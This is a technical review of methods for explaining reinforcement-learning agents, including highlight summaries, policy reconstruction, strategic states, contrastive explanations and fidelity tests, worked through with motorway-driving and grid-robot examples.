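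Suppose a summary of three clips contains two motorway exits, with scores of 15 and 14, and a merge onto a busy road, with a score of 6. The car then reaches a third exit with a score of 12. HIGHLIGHTS compares 12 with 6 and replaces the merge with the third exit, so the viewer sees three exits. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares 12 with the score of the more similar exit, either 15 or 14, and leaves the summary unchanged.

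However, the rule has no minimum distance. If a fallen tree blocks the road in a state with a score of 12, and the most similar state in the summary is the exit with a score of 14, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV discards the tree, even if the two states have little in common and the tree has a higher score than the merge. The rule also never compares the clips in the summary with each other, so two similar clips that entered early can both stay in it. Even so, the variant helped viewers with the hardest of Amir and Amir's comparisons between agents. Highlights are still a common baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025), which develops written summaries of policies, uses highlights as a baseline in its user study.

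Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a different rule for diversity. When a new clip would exceed the limit of *k*, they consider all *k* + 1 clips and keep the *k* that maximise

$$\max_{i,j} d(s_i,s_j) \times \min_{i,j} d(s_i,s_j)$$

where *d* is the distance between two states. If two clips are at distance zero, the product is zero, so the rule strongly penalises duplicates. Much then depends on the choice of distance. In their experiments with Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a road and a river, they used the difference in game score so that the clips would come from different stages of the game. By that measure, a frog dodging cars and a frog jumping between logs are identical if the score happens to be the same. Sequeira and Gervasio also found that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of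 a clip was the important one, so they made each clip fade in and out around the key moment.

Huang and colleagues record 10,000 time steps before selecting which states to show. They then sort the 1,000 most critical into ten groups with k-means++. This algorithm starts from ten well-separated centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The user sees the most critical state from each group and what the policy does there.

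The algorithm measures the similarity of states by the output of the neural network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its action. Two states are close if the network represents them in a similar way. This saves the designer from having to define a distance, but the summary then misses distinctions that the network misses. If the network represents a pedestrian and a lamp post in nearly the same way, they will probably fall into one group, and the user will see only one of them. The algorithm also requires access to the network's internals, whereas the criticality score needs only its outputs.

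Grouping gives less critical states a better chance of being shown than HIGHLIGHTS does. A state that ranks 900th can appear if it is the most critical in its group, but HIGHLIGHTS would leave it out if five higher-scoring states were far enough apart. Because the ten states shown are the most critical in their groups, they may not be typical of those groups.

None of these methods compares the agent's actions with another agent's. Two agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important states, so *I Don't Think So* (2021) selects states where two agents disagree.

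### States from which a user can reconstruct the policy

After watching a summary, a user has to guess what the agent does everywhere else. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose the states that should make this guess as accurate as possible. They look for a set *T* of *k* state–action pairs that solves

$$\max_{T} \rho\left(\hat{\pi}(T,M),\, \pi^*\right)$$

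where $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, *M* is a computational model of how the user generalises, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy that this model infers from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. They try two models of the user.

One model is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the user works out the agent's rewards from its behaviour and then predicts the actions that would earn the most reward. Suppose the car's reward is minus its tolls in euros, minus 0.40 for every minute of driving. The user knows that time and tolls both matter, but not how much a minute is worth. If the car pays €5.50 to save 15 minutes, a minute is worth at least about 37 cents. If it refuses to pay €6.50 for the same saving, a minute is worth at most about 43 cents. These two choices almost determine the reward, although the gap between the action values is only 0.5 in each. A free road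 that saves an hour has a gap of 24, but seeing the car take it shows only that the car prefers shorter trips. A summary designed for such users may therefore include close decisions that HIGHLIGHTS would rank near the bottom.

In general, if the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights *w*, each action *a* that the agent chooses over an alternative *a′* gives the constraint

$$w^{T}\left(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,a')}\right) \ge 0$$

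where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action *a* in state *s*. SCOT, an existing algorithm that Lage and colleagues adapt, adds trajectories one at a time until they rule out every set of weights that the complete policy rules out. A repeated situation adds no new constraint, so SCOT avoids repetition without a separate diversity rule. If the constraints are covered before the summary is full, Lage and colleagues fill the remaining places with random trajectories.

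The other model is imitation learning, in which the user ignores goals and assumes that the agent acts in a new state as it did in similar ones. Lage and colleagues represent states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spread the known actions along the links to predict the rest. To build a summary, they repeatedly add the state–action pair that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the states not shown.

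They tested both kinds of summary in simulations of a small Pac-Man game, HIV treatment and a 9-by-9 grid of coloured squares with different rewards. A summary usually worked best for the kind of user it was designed for, although in Pac-Man the reward-based user did about as well with either summary. These are the results for the four summaries that they later showed to people:

| Task | Summary designed for | Accuracy of a simulated user who imitates | Accuracy of a simulated user who infers rewards |
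|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Inferring rewards | 76% | 91% |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Inferring rewards | 24% | 91% |

Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time for HIV treatment and 20% on the grid, so two of the mismatched summaries on the grid were almost worthless. Lage and colleagues chose these four partly because they showed the advantage of matching, so the results probably make that advantage look more consistent than it is. The designer also has to guess how a user will generalise, and real participants didn't all generalise the same way.

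The summaries were also fairly long. On the coloured grid, the user sees 24 of the 81 squares, or about 30% of the states, and few real tasks would allow a designer to show that large a share. Larger summaries kept improving the imitation model's predictions.

Imitation-based selection also counts every wrong prediction equally, regardless of the stakes. If a dangerous state resembles no other state, showing it will correct at most one prediction, while showing a stretch of ordinary road may correct hundreds. A user could therefore predict 89% of a treatment policy's choices and still be wrong about the decisions a patient's health depends on. Lage and colleagues measure how much value the reconstructed policy loses, but the imitation method doesn't use this measure to select states.

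*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) extends reconstruction to agents whose action values are unavailable. It trains one group of models on recorded runs to estimate those values, trains a second group on a candidate summary alone, and compares the two groups. It also scores a summary by training a model to imitate the agent from it and measuring the probability the model assigns to the agent's actions in unseen states. Both approaches test what a machine can learn from a summary, which may differ from what a person learns.

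### Strategic states

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, select states that the agent passes through on its way to the goal. Their method, SSX, first finds the most likely path between every pair of states under the agent's policy. It then divides the states into groups, called meta-states, so that the agent can easily get from one state to another within a group. Finally, it selects the strategic states of each group, which lie on many of the paths that leave it. The number of such paths through state *s* in group Φ is

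$$C(s,\Phi) = \sum_{s' \in \Phi,\, s' \neq s}\;\sum_{s'' \notin \Phi} \mathbf{1}\left[s \in T(s',s'')\right]$$

where $T(s',s'')$ is the set of states on the most likely path from *s′* to *s″*, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if *s* is in that set and 0 otherwise. Suppose a room has 20 squares and one door, and 60 squares lie outside it. If the agent can reach all of them, then 19 × 60 = 1,140 paths go through the doorway, while none go through the far corner of the room. SSX adds strategic states one at a time and subtracts a penalty for states that are likely to lead to each other, so that it doesn't choose several squares around the same door.

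Luss and colleagues tested SSX on Four Rooms, a task in which an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid to reach a goal in the top right corner. SSX was given no information about the rooms, but its groups matched them almost exactly, and its strategic states were the doors. In each room next to the goal room, the top-ranked door led straight to the goal room. A value gap wouldn't pick out the doors. If the agent loses one point per move, a wrong step lowers its total by at most two points, whether it is in a doorway or in the middle of a room, because it can step back.

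Conversely, high-stakes states can make poor goals. An appendix to an earlier version, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies the best-minus-worst score to a small Pac-Man game in which the agent has to eat all the food and loses points for eating a power pill. In the states ranked most important, Pac-Man is right beside the pill, because a wrong move there would eat it and lose points. A viewer who took these states for goals would conclude that the agent was trying to reach the pill.

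SSX cannot handle every state of a larger game, so it considers only those that the agent can reach within a few moves of a starting position. This makes it a local method, and someone has to choose the starting positions. In the 2022 version's sensitivity tests, removing three pieces of food at random moved Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by an average of 0.63 squares. Extending the search from three moves to six moved it by 1.14 squares, a noticeable shift on a 10-by-7 board. SSX also does not account for danger, because its formula contains no rewards. It will not show a square beside a cliff if few paths out of the group cross that square, even if one wrong step there would be fatal.

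Luss and colleagues tested SSX with people who had technical backgrounds but were not necessarily AI experts. Each participant saw ten SSX explanations and ten based on a decision tree that imitates the agent, with the tree's rules drawn on pictures of the game board. For each explanation, they judged whether the agent was trying to eat the food or hunt the ghost, or answered "unclear". The researchers received 37 responses and removed five as probable duplicates. Participants were right significantly more often with SSX (p = 0.01). They also rated its explanations more complete, sufficient, satisfying and easy to understand.

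Participants called fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations unclear, but more than 25% of those based on the tree. Since "unclear" was never the right answer, some of the difference in accuracy may have come from people declining to guess. The task was also fairly easy, because participants only had to choose between two aims they already knew. The study suggests that intermediate goals reveal an agent's purpose better than rules that group states by action. It doesn't show that they work better than critical states, because Luss and colleagues left HIGHLIGHTS out of the comparison. They explained that it needs estimates of action values and that its important states are not necessarily goals.

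### How often a situation occurs

A HIGHLIGHTS summary doesn't show how common each situation is. If a car misses its exit once in 200 trips and one of the five clips shows that trip, a viewer may think the car often gets lost. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice of agent by pointing to a single event. They recommend that summaries reflect how likely each situation is, and that users be told this, but HIGHLIGHTS does neither.

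The number of simulations also affects how unusual the clips are. Suppose a very high-scoring situation arises in one game out of 100. The chance that it occurs at least once is about 39% in 50 games and over 99% in 500. A designer who runs more simulations will tend to produce a summary of rarer events, and the viewer cannot tell that this has happened.

Random clips would show common situations more often, but five of them could easily miss a rare and dangerous one. Clustering doesn't show how common a situation is, because it takes one example from each group, whether the group has 600 states or four. Huang and colleagues could have shown each group's size beside its example, but this would count only states in the most critical 10%. SSX normally counts each path once, however rarely the agent takes it, though Luss and colleagues mention weighting the paths by likelihood as an option.

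Sequeira and Gervasio count how often the agent visits each state and select clips of the most common states, the least common or both. They also select states where the agent's choice of action is consistent or varied, and states whose value is higher or lower than that of every state that can follow. They compared 11 kinds of summary in a study with 77 participants, each of whom saw six kinds. The participants watched three Frogger agents: a skilled one, one that could see cars from too far away and was overcautious on the road, and one trained with such a heavy penalty for drowning that it never entered the river.

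In one question, participants said where each agent needed more practice. The researchers measured the distance between these answers and where the agents actually died, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. For the overcautious agent, the distance was 0.75 when participants saw only rare situations, 0.16 when they saw only common ones and 0.04 when they saw two of each. For the skilled agent, all three summaries gave distances of 0.02 or less. For the agent that avoided the river, none of the 11 kinds of summary gave a distance below 0.44. The measure may be partly responsible, since a viewer could reasonably say that this agent needed practice on the river, where it never died.

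Showing only favourable or only unfavourable moments also misled participants about some of the agents. For the skilled agent, the distance on the practice question was 0.01 with high-value states and 0.35 with low-value ones. For the overcautious agent, it was 0.47 with high-value states and 0.08 with low-value ones. A designer would already need to know the agent's weaknesses to choose the better of the two.

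A summary drawn from simulations cannot include situations that never arise in them. Saulières describes a 2022 method that addresses this by using a separate, exploratory policy to reach a variety of states that the agent did not see in training. The agent then takes over, and the clips show what it does from there. This can reveal how the agent copes with unfamiliar situations, though it might never get into some of them by itself.

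## Statements about what the alternatives would lead to

A contrastive statement describes what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a clip of its behavior doesn't show. When the car leaves the motorway, for example, the passenger might read that staying on would have made her trip fifteen minutes longer. To write such a statement, a program has to choose an alternative and predict where it leads. Some programs compare the moves possible in a critical state, and others build the alternative from the user's question.

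### Responsibility and constrictiveness

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* gives every action in a critical state two numbers, called responsibility and constrictiveness. The names come from social science, where an action is more responsible for an outcome if the outcome would change more without it, and a decision is more constrictive if it leaves fewer decisions open.

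Responsibility is the action's impact ω (the average value of the squares where the robot may end up) minus the lowest impact among the enabled actions:

$$\zeta(s,a) = \omega(s,a) - \min_{a' \in A(s)} \omega(s,a')$$

At grid 10, south has a responsibility of 4 and east has 0. The higher figure equals the spread that made grid 10 critical.

Constrictiveness counts the options that the robot will still have at later critical states. The planner builds a search tree of everything that can follow the action until the robot reaches its destination, and adds up the enabled actions at the critical states in the tree:

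$$K(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in \mathcal{T}(s,a)\,\cap\, S_c} |A(s')|$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ is the tree and $S_c$ is the set of critical states. If the robot goes south, the only critical state ahead is grid 14, which has two possible moves. If it goes east, it will pass grids 12 and 7, each of which has two possible moves.

| Move at grid 10 | Impact (expected distance) | Responsibility | Options left (constrictiveness) |
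|---|---|---|---|
| East | 5.667 | 0 | 4 |
| South | 9.667 | 4 | 2 |

Responsibility and constrictiveness are both easy to misread. A shorter distance is better here, so the recommended move, east, has the lowest responsibility, and someone who took "most responsible" to mean "best" would send the robot south. If the designer had recorded the same distances as negative rewards, the impacts would be −5.667 for east and −9.667 for south, and the responsibilities would swap, to 4 for east and 0 for south. Constrictiveness counts what remains open, so east is the less constrictive move even though its number is higher.

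The count is also a rough measure of flexibility. One of the two options at grid 14 is to move west into a dead end, so going south leaves only one useful option there. When the threshold α is 0, a square with two equally short ways forward isn't critical, so its options don't count, even though the robot could change its route there without lengthening its trip. The count could therefore be 0 on a map with many interchangeable roads.

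### From numbers to sentences

The researchers put these results into fixed sentence patterns. The simplest is "We move east at grid 10." A version that uses responsibility adds "because it leads to the shortest route", and one that uses constrictiveness adds "because it leads to the most flexible future route". East is better on both measures, so the combined explanation is that it leads to "the shortest and most flexible future route". At grids 12 and 7, the only stated reason is distance. After covering the four critical squares on the route, the explanation ends with "All other decisions result in equivalent routes."

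With α = 0, that last sentence is correct, because the planner has left out only squares where the choice doesn't affect the distance. With a higher α, the sentence would be false, because the planner would also leave out squares where the choice makes a small difference.

The sentences omit much of what the planner has calculated. They don't mention south, so a reader has to work out what the comparison is with, and they don't give the size of the difference. The wording would be "the shortest route" whether the gap was 4 squares or 0.04. "Going south would make the trip about four squares longer" would be just as easy to read and would let the user see whether the choice matters. Participants rated the sentence about distance above the bare statement of the move, but such ratings don't show whether anyone noticed what was missing.

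The enabled moves limit the questions the planner can answer. The robot arrives at grid 10 from the north and the model doesn't allow it to turn back, so a user who wonders why it doesn't go back will get an answer about going south.

The same three researchers later built a system that lets users ask questions about a robot's plan (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020, *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*). A program follows the plan from its start, checks each state the robot may reach, and writes a sentence if the user wants that state explained. Users choose the objective, the part of the route, the level of detail and the vocabulary. They can then ask why the robot moves east at grid 12 "rather than taking a different action". The answer is that moving east is part of the optimal plan for the shortest route, while a different action "cannot guarantee the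 shortest route".

This answer tells the user little, because it would be the same for every alternative. It can also be false, because when two moves are equally short, either can guarantee the shortest route. To give a better answer, the program would have to identify which alternative the user means and work out its consequences.

### Turning a question into a policy

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a method for doing this. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to a goal at the top right, while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user asks why it moves up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The foil here is a whole course of action, so the method turns it into a policy:

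1. Translate states and results into terms that the user understands, such as "next to a wall" or "in a trap". Classifiers can learn to recognise these, and the designer marks each result as good or bad.
2. Give the actions in the user's question a bonus, and add it to the agent's own action values: $Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$. Here $Q_t$ contains the learned values, $Q_I$ the bonuses and $Q_f$ the values of the foil policy.
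3. Simulate the agent's policy and the foil policy from the same state.
4. List the situations and results that occur under one policy but not under the other.

If the passenger asks why the car doesn't stay on the motorway, the bonus for staying on must exceed the gap of 15 between the two action values at the exit. A bonus of 16 raises the value of staying on from −25 to −9, so the foil policy stays on. The −9 is only used to make the simulated car choose that action and is not a prediction about the trip. The simulation then shows how long the trip takes.

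Van der Waa and colleagues use a bonus instead of a fixed list of actions because they want the foil policy to behave like the agent. The agent can still take an action that the user didn't mention if this creates more chances to do what the user asked about. They calculate the bonus from a reward for each queried action:

$$R_I = (1+\epsilon)\,\frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\,w\,\Delta R, \qquad w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

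Here $\Delta R$ is the immediate reward of the queried action minus that of the learned action, $\gamma_f$ and γ are the discount factors of the bonus and the agent, and ε is a small margin. The weight *w* shrinks as the distance *d* from the state in question grows, so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour.

As printed, this formula doesn't always do what the researchers intend. The method needs a bonus larger than the gap between the agent's learned values for the two actions. But the difference $\Delta R$ is negative when the queried action has the lower immediate reward, so the bonus becomes a penalty. The car loses one point in the next minute whether it stays on or leaves, so the bonus is zero although it needs to exceed 15. Setting $\gamma_f$ to 0 also makes the bonus zero, although the text describes this setting as a way to force the queried action.

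The comparison in step 4 can also leave out the most important difference. Suppose the agent's route passes through the forest and reaches the goal, while the user's route ends in a trap. Van der Waa and colleagues propose two ways of comparing the routes. One lists only what is unique to the agent's route, which is the forest and the goal. The other also lists what is unique to the user's route, which is the trap. Both methods ignore quantities, so they show no difference between the two motorway policies, which both reach the destination, unless the designer has defined a result such as "arrives late".

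In a pilot study, 82 participants compared pairs of example explanations for the grid task and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. The examples differed in whether they explained the next action or the whole policy, and in whether they gave a contrast with the second-best option or listed all the consequences. Participants then said what had guided their choices, and they tended to favour explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next move was usually obvious in this small task, which may have made explanations of single actions seem trivial.

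The pilot measured preference, not whether participants could predict the agent. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) did test prediction, though with a different kind of contrast. Its explanations were decision trees that gave either all of an agent's actions or only those that differed from a simple rule the participants had memorised. The complete trees generally worked better than the contrastive ones when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. A contrast therefore isn't necessarily easier to use, since the reader also has to remember the other half of the comparison.

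### One deviation or a lasting one

"What if the car had stayed on?" can mean that the car passes this exit and then tries to get back, or that it stays on the motorway for good. The value of −25 applies only to the first case; in the second, the car never arrives.

An ordinary action value assumes that the agent deviates from its policy only once. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating brings an immediate reward, but each time there is a 50% chance of ending up in a bad state permanently. They set the rewards so that eating once and then always abstaining is worse by a small amount ε than abstaining from the start. If the agent keeps eating until it reaches the bad state, the loss is ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε when γ = 0.9, but the ordinary action value includes only the loss of ε from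 eating once.

The same thing happens at grid 10. When the move south fails, the impact formula uses a remaining distance of 6.666, which the robot can achieve only by going east. The difference of 4 therefore applies to a robot that tries south once and goes east if it gets stuck. A robot that keeps trying south until it gets through has an expected distance of 11.11, compared with 6.67 for going east, so the difference is 4.44. The correction is small because the robot rarely gets stuck.

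In other tasks the correction can be large. Bellemare and colleagues also used a bicycle simulator with time steps of a hundredth of a second, in which a successful ride takes at least 50,000 steps. Changing one action hardly affects such a ride. The same is true of a car that makes ten decisions a second, so an explanation that changes just one of them will usually show that the alternative makes no difference.

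Deviating for only one step can also make a good alternative look bad. Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry and the passenger asks why it doesn't overtake. If the program moves the car into the left lane for one step and then returns control to a policy that tends to keep to the right lane, the car pulls in behind the lorry again. The program will report that overtaking gains nothing, although a car that stayed in the left lane would have got past.

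In van der Waa and colleagues' method, the length of the deviation depends on both σ, which the designer sets, and the size of the bonus. Suppose the bonus starts at twice the gap between the action values, and the gap stays the same as the agent moves. The queried action then loses its advantage when the weight falls to one half, at a distance of about 0.83σ. A user who doesn't know these settings cannot tell how long a deviation the explanation assumes.

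Other methods set the length of the deviation directly. One algorithm in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) makes a fixed number of deviations and then follows the policy again. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) looks for the best alternative that differs from the recorded actions in at most *k* steps. The user learns what could have gone better but can't choose which alternative to ask about.

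*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to let users describe an alternative in ordinary words. The agent controls two pumps that keep the water in four connected tanks at the right levels. A user can ask about a fixed pump voltage, a more "conservative" style of control or a completely different controller, which a language model programs. In the paper's examples, the alternative lasts 200 seconds, or ten decisions, and then the agent takes over again.

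For a more conservative style, the program smooths the agent's actions:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\right)$$

With α = 0.3, each new action moves only 30% of the way from the previous new action towards the agent's original choice. In another example, the water level in one tank first moved away from its target, and the user asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The simulation showed that this would immediately fix the problem in that tank, but worsen a similar problem in a second tank and reduce overall performance. A comparison over a single time step would probably have missed the later harm.

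Using GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples, the system matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation. Most errors involved questions about styles of behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which fit more than one category. The tests did not measure whether users understood the explanations.

### Whose values and which model

A statement about what an alternative would lead to can be based on the agent's learned values, which reflect its experience in training, or on a simulation of what the agent would do now. The two may disagree. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, attribute such mismatches to chance, differences between the training and test environments, and biases in how the agent learns.

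Learned values are also limited because they are totals. If the car values staying on at −25, that number could reflect a long detour or a traffic jam. Yau and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can recover the expected events from the values after training. In their example, two routes lead through different states to the same reward of 2, so the value at the start doesn't show which route the agent expects to take.

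During training, the agent keeps a belief map alongside each action value. The map estimates how often the agent will later visit each state and take each action there. The agent updates the map in step with the values, and if both start at zero, multiplying the map by the rewards gives exactly the action value. Neural networks start from random numbers, so this guarantee doesn't hold for them. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience stopped taking cards too early, and its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A simulation with the real odds would not have shown this error.

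But an explanation based only on learned values can mislead users about what would happen if the agent chose differently. In Acrobot, the jointed-arm game, Clifford and colleagues simulated alternatives to the run that the plain value gap ranked highest. Several reached the goal in fewer steps than the agent had. They found better alternatives in LunarLander too. In both games, it would have been false to claim that any other choice would have been worse, so a program should simulate the alternative before making such a claim.

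The simulation's accuracy depends on its model. Van der Waa and colleagues use the real transition probabilities if available and otherwise suggest learning a model from experience. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe a simple method of trying each action in each state *k* times and counting the results. If an action has a 1% chance of leading into a trap and *k* is 20, the model has an 82% chance of never recording the trap. A model learned from the agent's normal behaviour is likely to be least accurate for unusual alternatives, which are often the ones that users ask about.

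Even with a perfect model, a program that shows only one future can leave out risks. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step. If the foil route carries a 5% risk of a crash at each of ten steps, the most probable run contains no crash, although the chance of at least one is about 40%. They also mention building a Markov chain, which keeps the probabilities of all possible runs.

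Users sometimes want to know about a single run rather than an average. A passenger stuck in a jam after leaving the motorway may ask whether staying on would have been better *today*. *ACTER* (2024) addresses this kind of question by repeating a recorded run with its chance events, such as the weather or the behaviour of other cars, held fixed. The alternative may be better on this trip even if the agent's choice is better on average, but only the average helps the passenger judge the policy.

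### When "because" is justified

The explanation "Because it leads to the shortest and most flexible future route" gives two reasons for moving east, but the robot's planner minimised only distance. The researchers calculated flexibility separately, and it did not affect the choice of route.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for such cases. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If going south were guaranteed to be as short as going east, the robot would have no reason to prefer east, so by this test it intended to take a short route. If going south left four options open but was still four squares longer, the robot would still go east, so it did not intend to keep its options open. An accurate sentence would say that the robot moves east because that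 route is shortest, and that the route also leaves more decisions open.

The test is easy to apply to a planner with a known objective and to agents that store their reasons explicitly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers agents that choose actions from programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. If a user asks why such an agent fetched its own card instead of someone else's on the way to getting coffee, it answers that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the program combines the reasons that apply to each possible one. The word "because" is justified in these explanations, since the beliefs and preferences are part of the procedure that selected the action.

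A learned policy may not compare outcomes when it acts, since its network may map a picture of the road directly to a steering angle. In that case, a simulation can show that leaving the motorway saves fifteen minutes, but not that the car left for that reason.

Explanations written by the agent itself don't solve this problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model to decide whether to intervene and give its reasons. Training raised the agreement between the intervention type named in those reasons and the correct type from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. The paper warns that this doesn't show that the reasons reflect the model's internal reasoning.

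An agent's reasons differ most from the actual consequences when the agent is wrong. For example, the car that has swapped its two values at the exit drives past it. It would be false to say that the car stayed on because that is faster. Staying on takes fifteen minutes longer, but that fact doesn't explain the choice. If the car acts on its values, the accurate explanation is that it stayed on because it had learned to expect to save fifteen minutes, and that this expectation is wrong by half an hour. A program needs both the learned values and a reliable simulation to produce this explanation.

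## Computational tests of whether the chosen states decide the outcome

A state's high criticality score is a prediction that the agent's choice there matters. Researchers test this in a simulator by letting the agent act as usual except in the highlighted states, where a program replaces its action. They then repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen states. If the highlighted states are critical, changing the actions there should reduce the return much more than changing them in the random states.

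### Replacing the agent's actions

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of the agent's policy, and let $\pi_S$ be the same policy with random actions in a set of states *S*. The loss is

$$L(S) = J(\pi) - J(\pi_S)$$

and the test compares the loss for the highlighted states with the average loss for random sets of the same size.

Suppose a car makes 200 decisions on a trip and only four matter, each at an exit where deciding by coin flip whether to leave adds 7.5 minutes on average. Randomising all four adds about 30 minutes if the delays are additive. Four random states contain 0.08 exits on average, so randomising them adds about 0.6 minutes. With 60 states in each set, randomising the highlighted states still adds about 30 minutes, but 60 random states contain 1.2 exits on average, so randomising them adds about 9 minutes. The contrast is therefore clearest for small sets, which are also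 what users see.

The result depends on what replaces the agent's action. In the earlier comparison of state A, which has one disastrous action, with state B, which has only one good action, a random action causes a slightly larger loss in B, but the worst action causes a larger loss in A. Random replacements therefore favour the best-minus-mean score, and worst-case replacements favour best minus worst. Best minus mean is itself an estimate of the loss from one random action, so testing it with random replacements mainly checks whether the agent's value estimates are right.

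It also matters how many actions in a row the program replaces. A car that makes ten decisions a second will usually recover from one random steering command. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, introduced a test that alters a whole stretch of a run. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, describe how it works:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded run by importance.
2. Find the continuous stretch of a given length that contains the most top-ranked steps.
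3. Replay the run up to the start of that stretch.
4. Force the agent to act at random until the stretch ends, then let it finish the run by itself.
5. Compute a fidelity score from the change in reward.

A fair control for this version is a randomly chosen stretch of the same length, because scattered random actions may be easier or harder for an agent to recover from than consecutive ones.

A test should count both gains and losses in return. At the exit where the car has swapped its two values, it drives past, and deciding by coin flip instead would save 7.5 minutes on average. A test that gives credit only for losses would lower a summary's score for including this exit, although it is the car's worst mistake and a passenger would want to see it.

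A good result shows that the highlighted states matter to this agent in this simulator. The test doesn't measure what a viewer would learn from the highlights, because nobody looks at them during the test. Five nearly identical frames from the approach to one exit could pass easily, and so could states that the designer shows as unreadable lists of numbers.

### Finding critical frames in videos

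Some methods learn to detect critical states from recorded runs and their results. *EDGE* predicts the final reward of a run with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on how similar the inputs are. It combines this with an interpretable predictor, which shows how much each step contributes. Cheng and colleagues, including three of EDGE's four creators, say it works poorly on long runs and needs a separate model for every new run.

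Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only videos and their returns. Their Deep State Identifier needs neither the agent's actions nor its policy. It consists of two neural networks. The return predictor *G* estimates the return from a video. The detector gives each frame a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the frame by that number, so that frames with low numbers fade out. If *s* is the video, *m* the list of numbers and *y* the true return, the detector learns to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

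$$\ell\big(G(s \circ m),\,y\big), \qquad \|m\|_1, \qquad -\,\ell\big(G(s \circ (1-m)),\,y\big)$$

where ℓ is the prediction error. The first term is small if the return is still predictable from the frames that the detector keeps. The second penalises keeping many frames. The third is small if the discarded frames are useless for predicting the return, which discourages the detector from leaving out something important just to keep few frames.

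Liu and colleagues first tried this in a grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a room and reach a ball. They labelled the critical states by hand, such as those just before the agent picks up the key. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of labelled states it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 80% with all three terms and 69% with the first alone. The detector also took account of earlier events. States just before or after the agent opened an ordinary door received an average score of 81 out of 100 if the agent had the key and 67 if it did not. States far from any key or door averaged 54, so even unimportant states scored fairly high.

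A frame can help predict the return even if the agent's choice of action there doesn't matter. In Pong, where players hit a ball with paddles, a frame with the ball already past the agent's paddle shows that the agent has lost the point, but no action can change that. In the grid world, the high scores cover moments just after a door opens as well as just before. A detector that learns only to predict returns may therefore highlight the consequences of a decision.

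Changing the agent's actions can show whether the selected frames are also decisive. Liu and colleagues disturbed the agent's action in the 30 frames of Pong that their detector ranked highest, and its win rate fell by 77.7 percentage points. They compared this with 65.5 points for EDGE and between 20 and 30 points for four older methods, all figures that they took from the EDGE paper. They also disturbed 30 random frames, both for the policy that had supplied the training videos and for policies that the detector had never encountered:

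| Policy under test | 30 random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | −54.9 | −77.7 | −85.9 |
| Different random seed | −63.3 | −30.7 | −85.5 |
| Different amount of training | −50.2 | −30.6 | −83.7 |
| Different network architecture | −49.9 | −39.6 | −76.5 |

The figures are changes in win rate in percentage points. The paper prints the first one, 54.9, without a minus sign, presumably by mistake. Random frames lower the win rate a lot in Pong, probably because the recorded episodes are only 200 frames long, so 30 frames make up 15% of an episode. Much of the detector's 77.7-point fall on its own policy would therefore have happened with any 30 frames, and its advantage over chance is about 23 points. EDGE's advantage would be only about 11 points, and the four older methods would be far worse than chance.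 The comparisons with EDGE and the older methods are uncertain because Guo and colleagues may have tested a different agent, but they show how misleading a ranking of methods can be without a random control.

The table also shows that criticality depends on the policy. When a detector was trained on one policy, the frames it selected mattered less to the other policies than random frames did. If a manufacturer retrains its car, highlights from the old version may therefore not suit the new one. Training the detector on videos from several policies solved this problem in Pong, at least for policies similar to those tested.

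The same method can show how two agents differ. Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to tell two policies apart in the grid world. Both policies reached the ball, but one always entered a useless room after picking up the key, a difference that a comparison of success rates would have missed. The detector gave its highest scores to the states inside that room.

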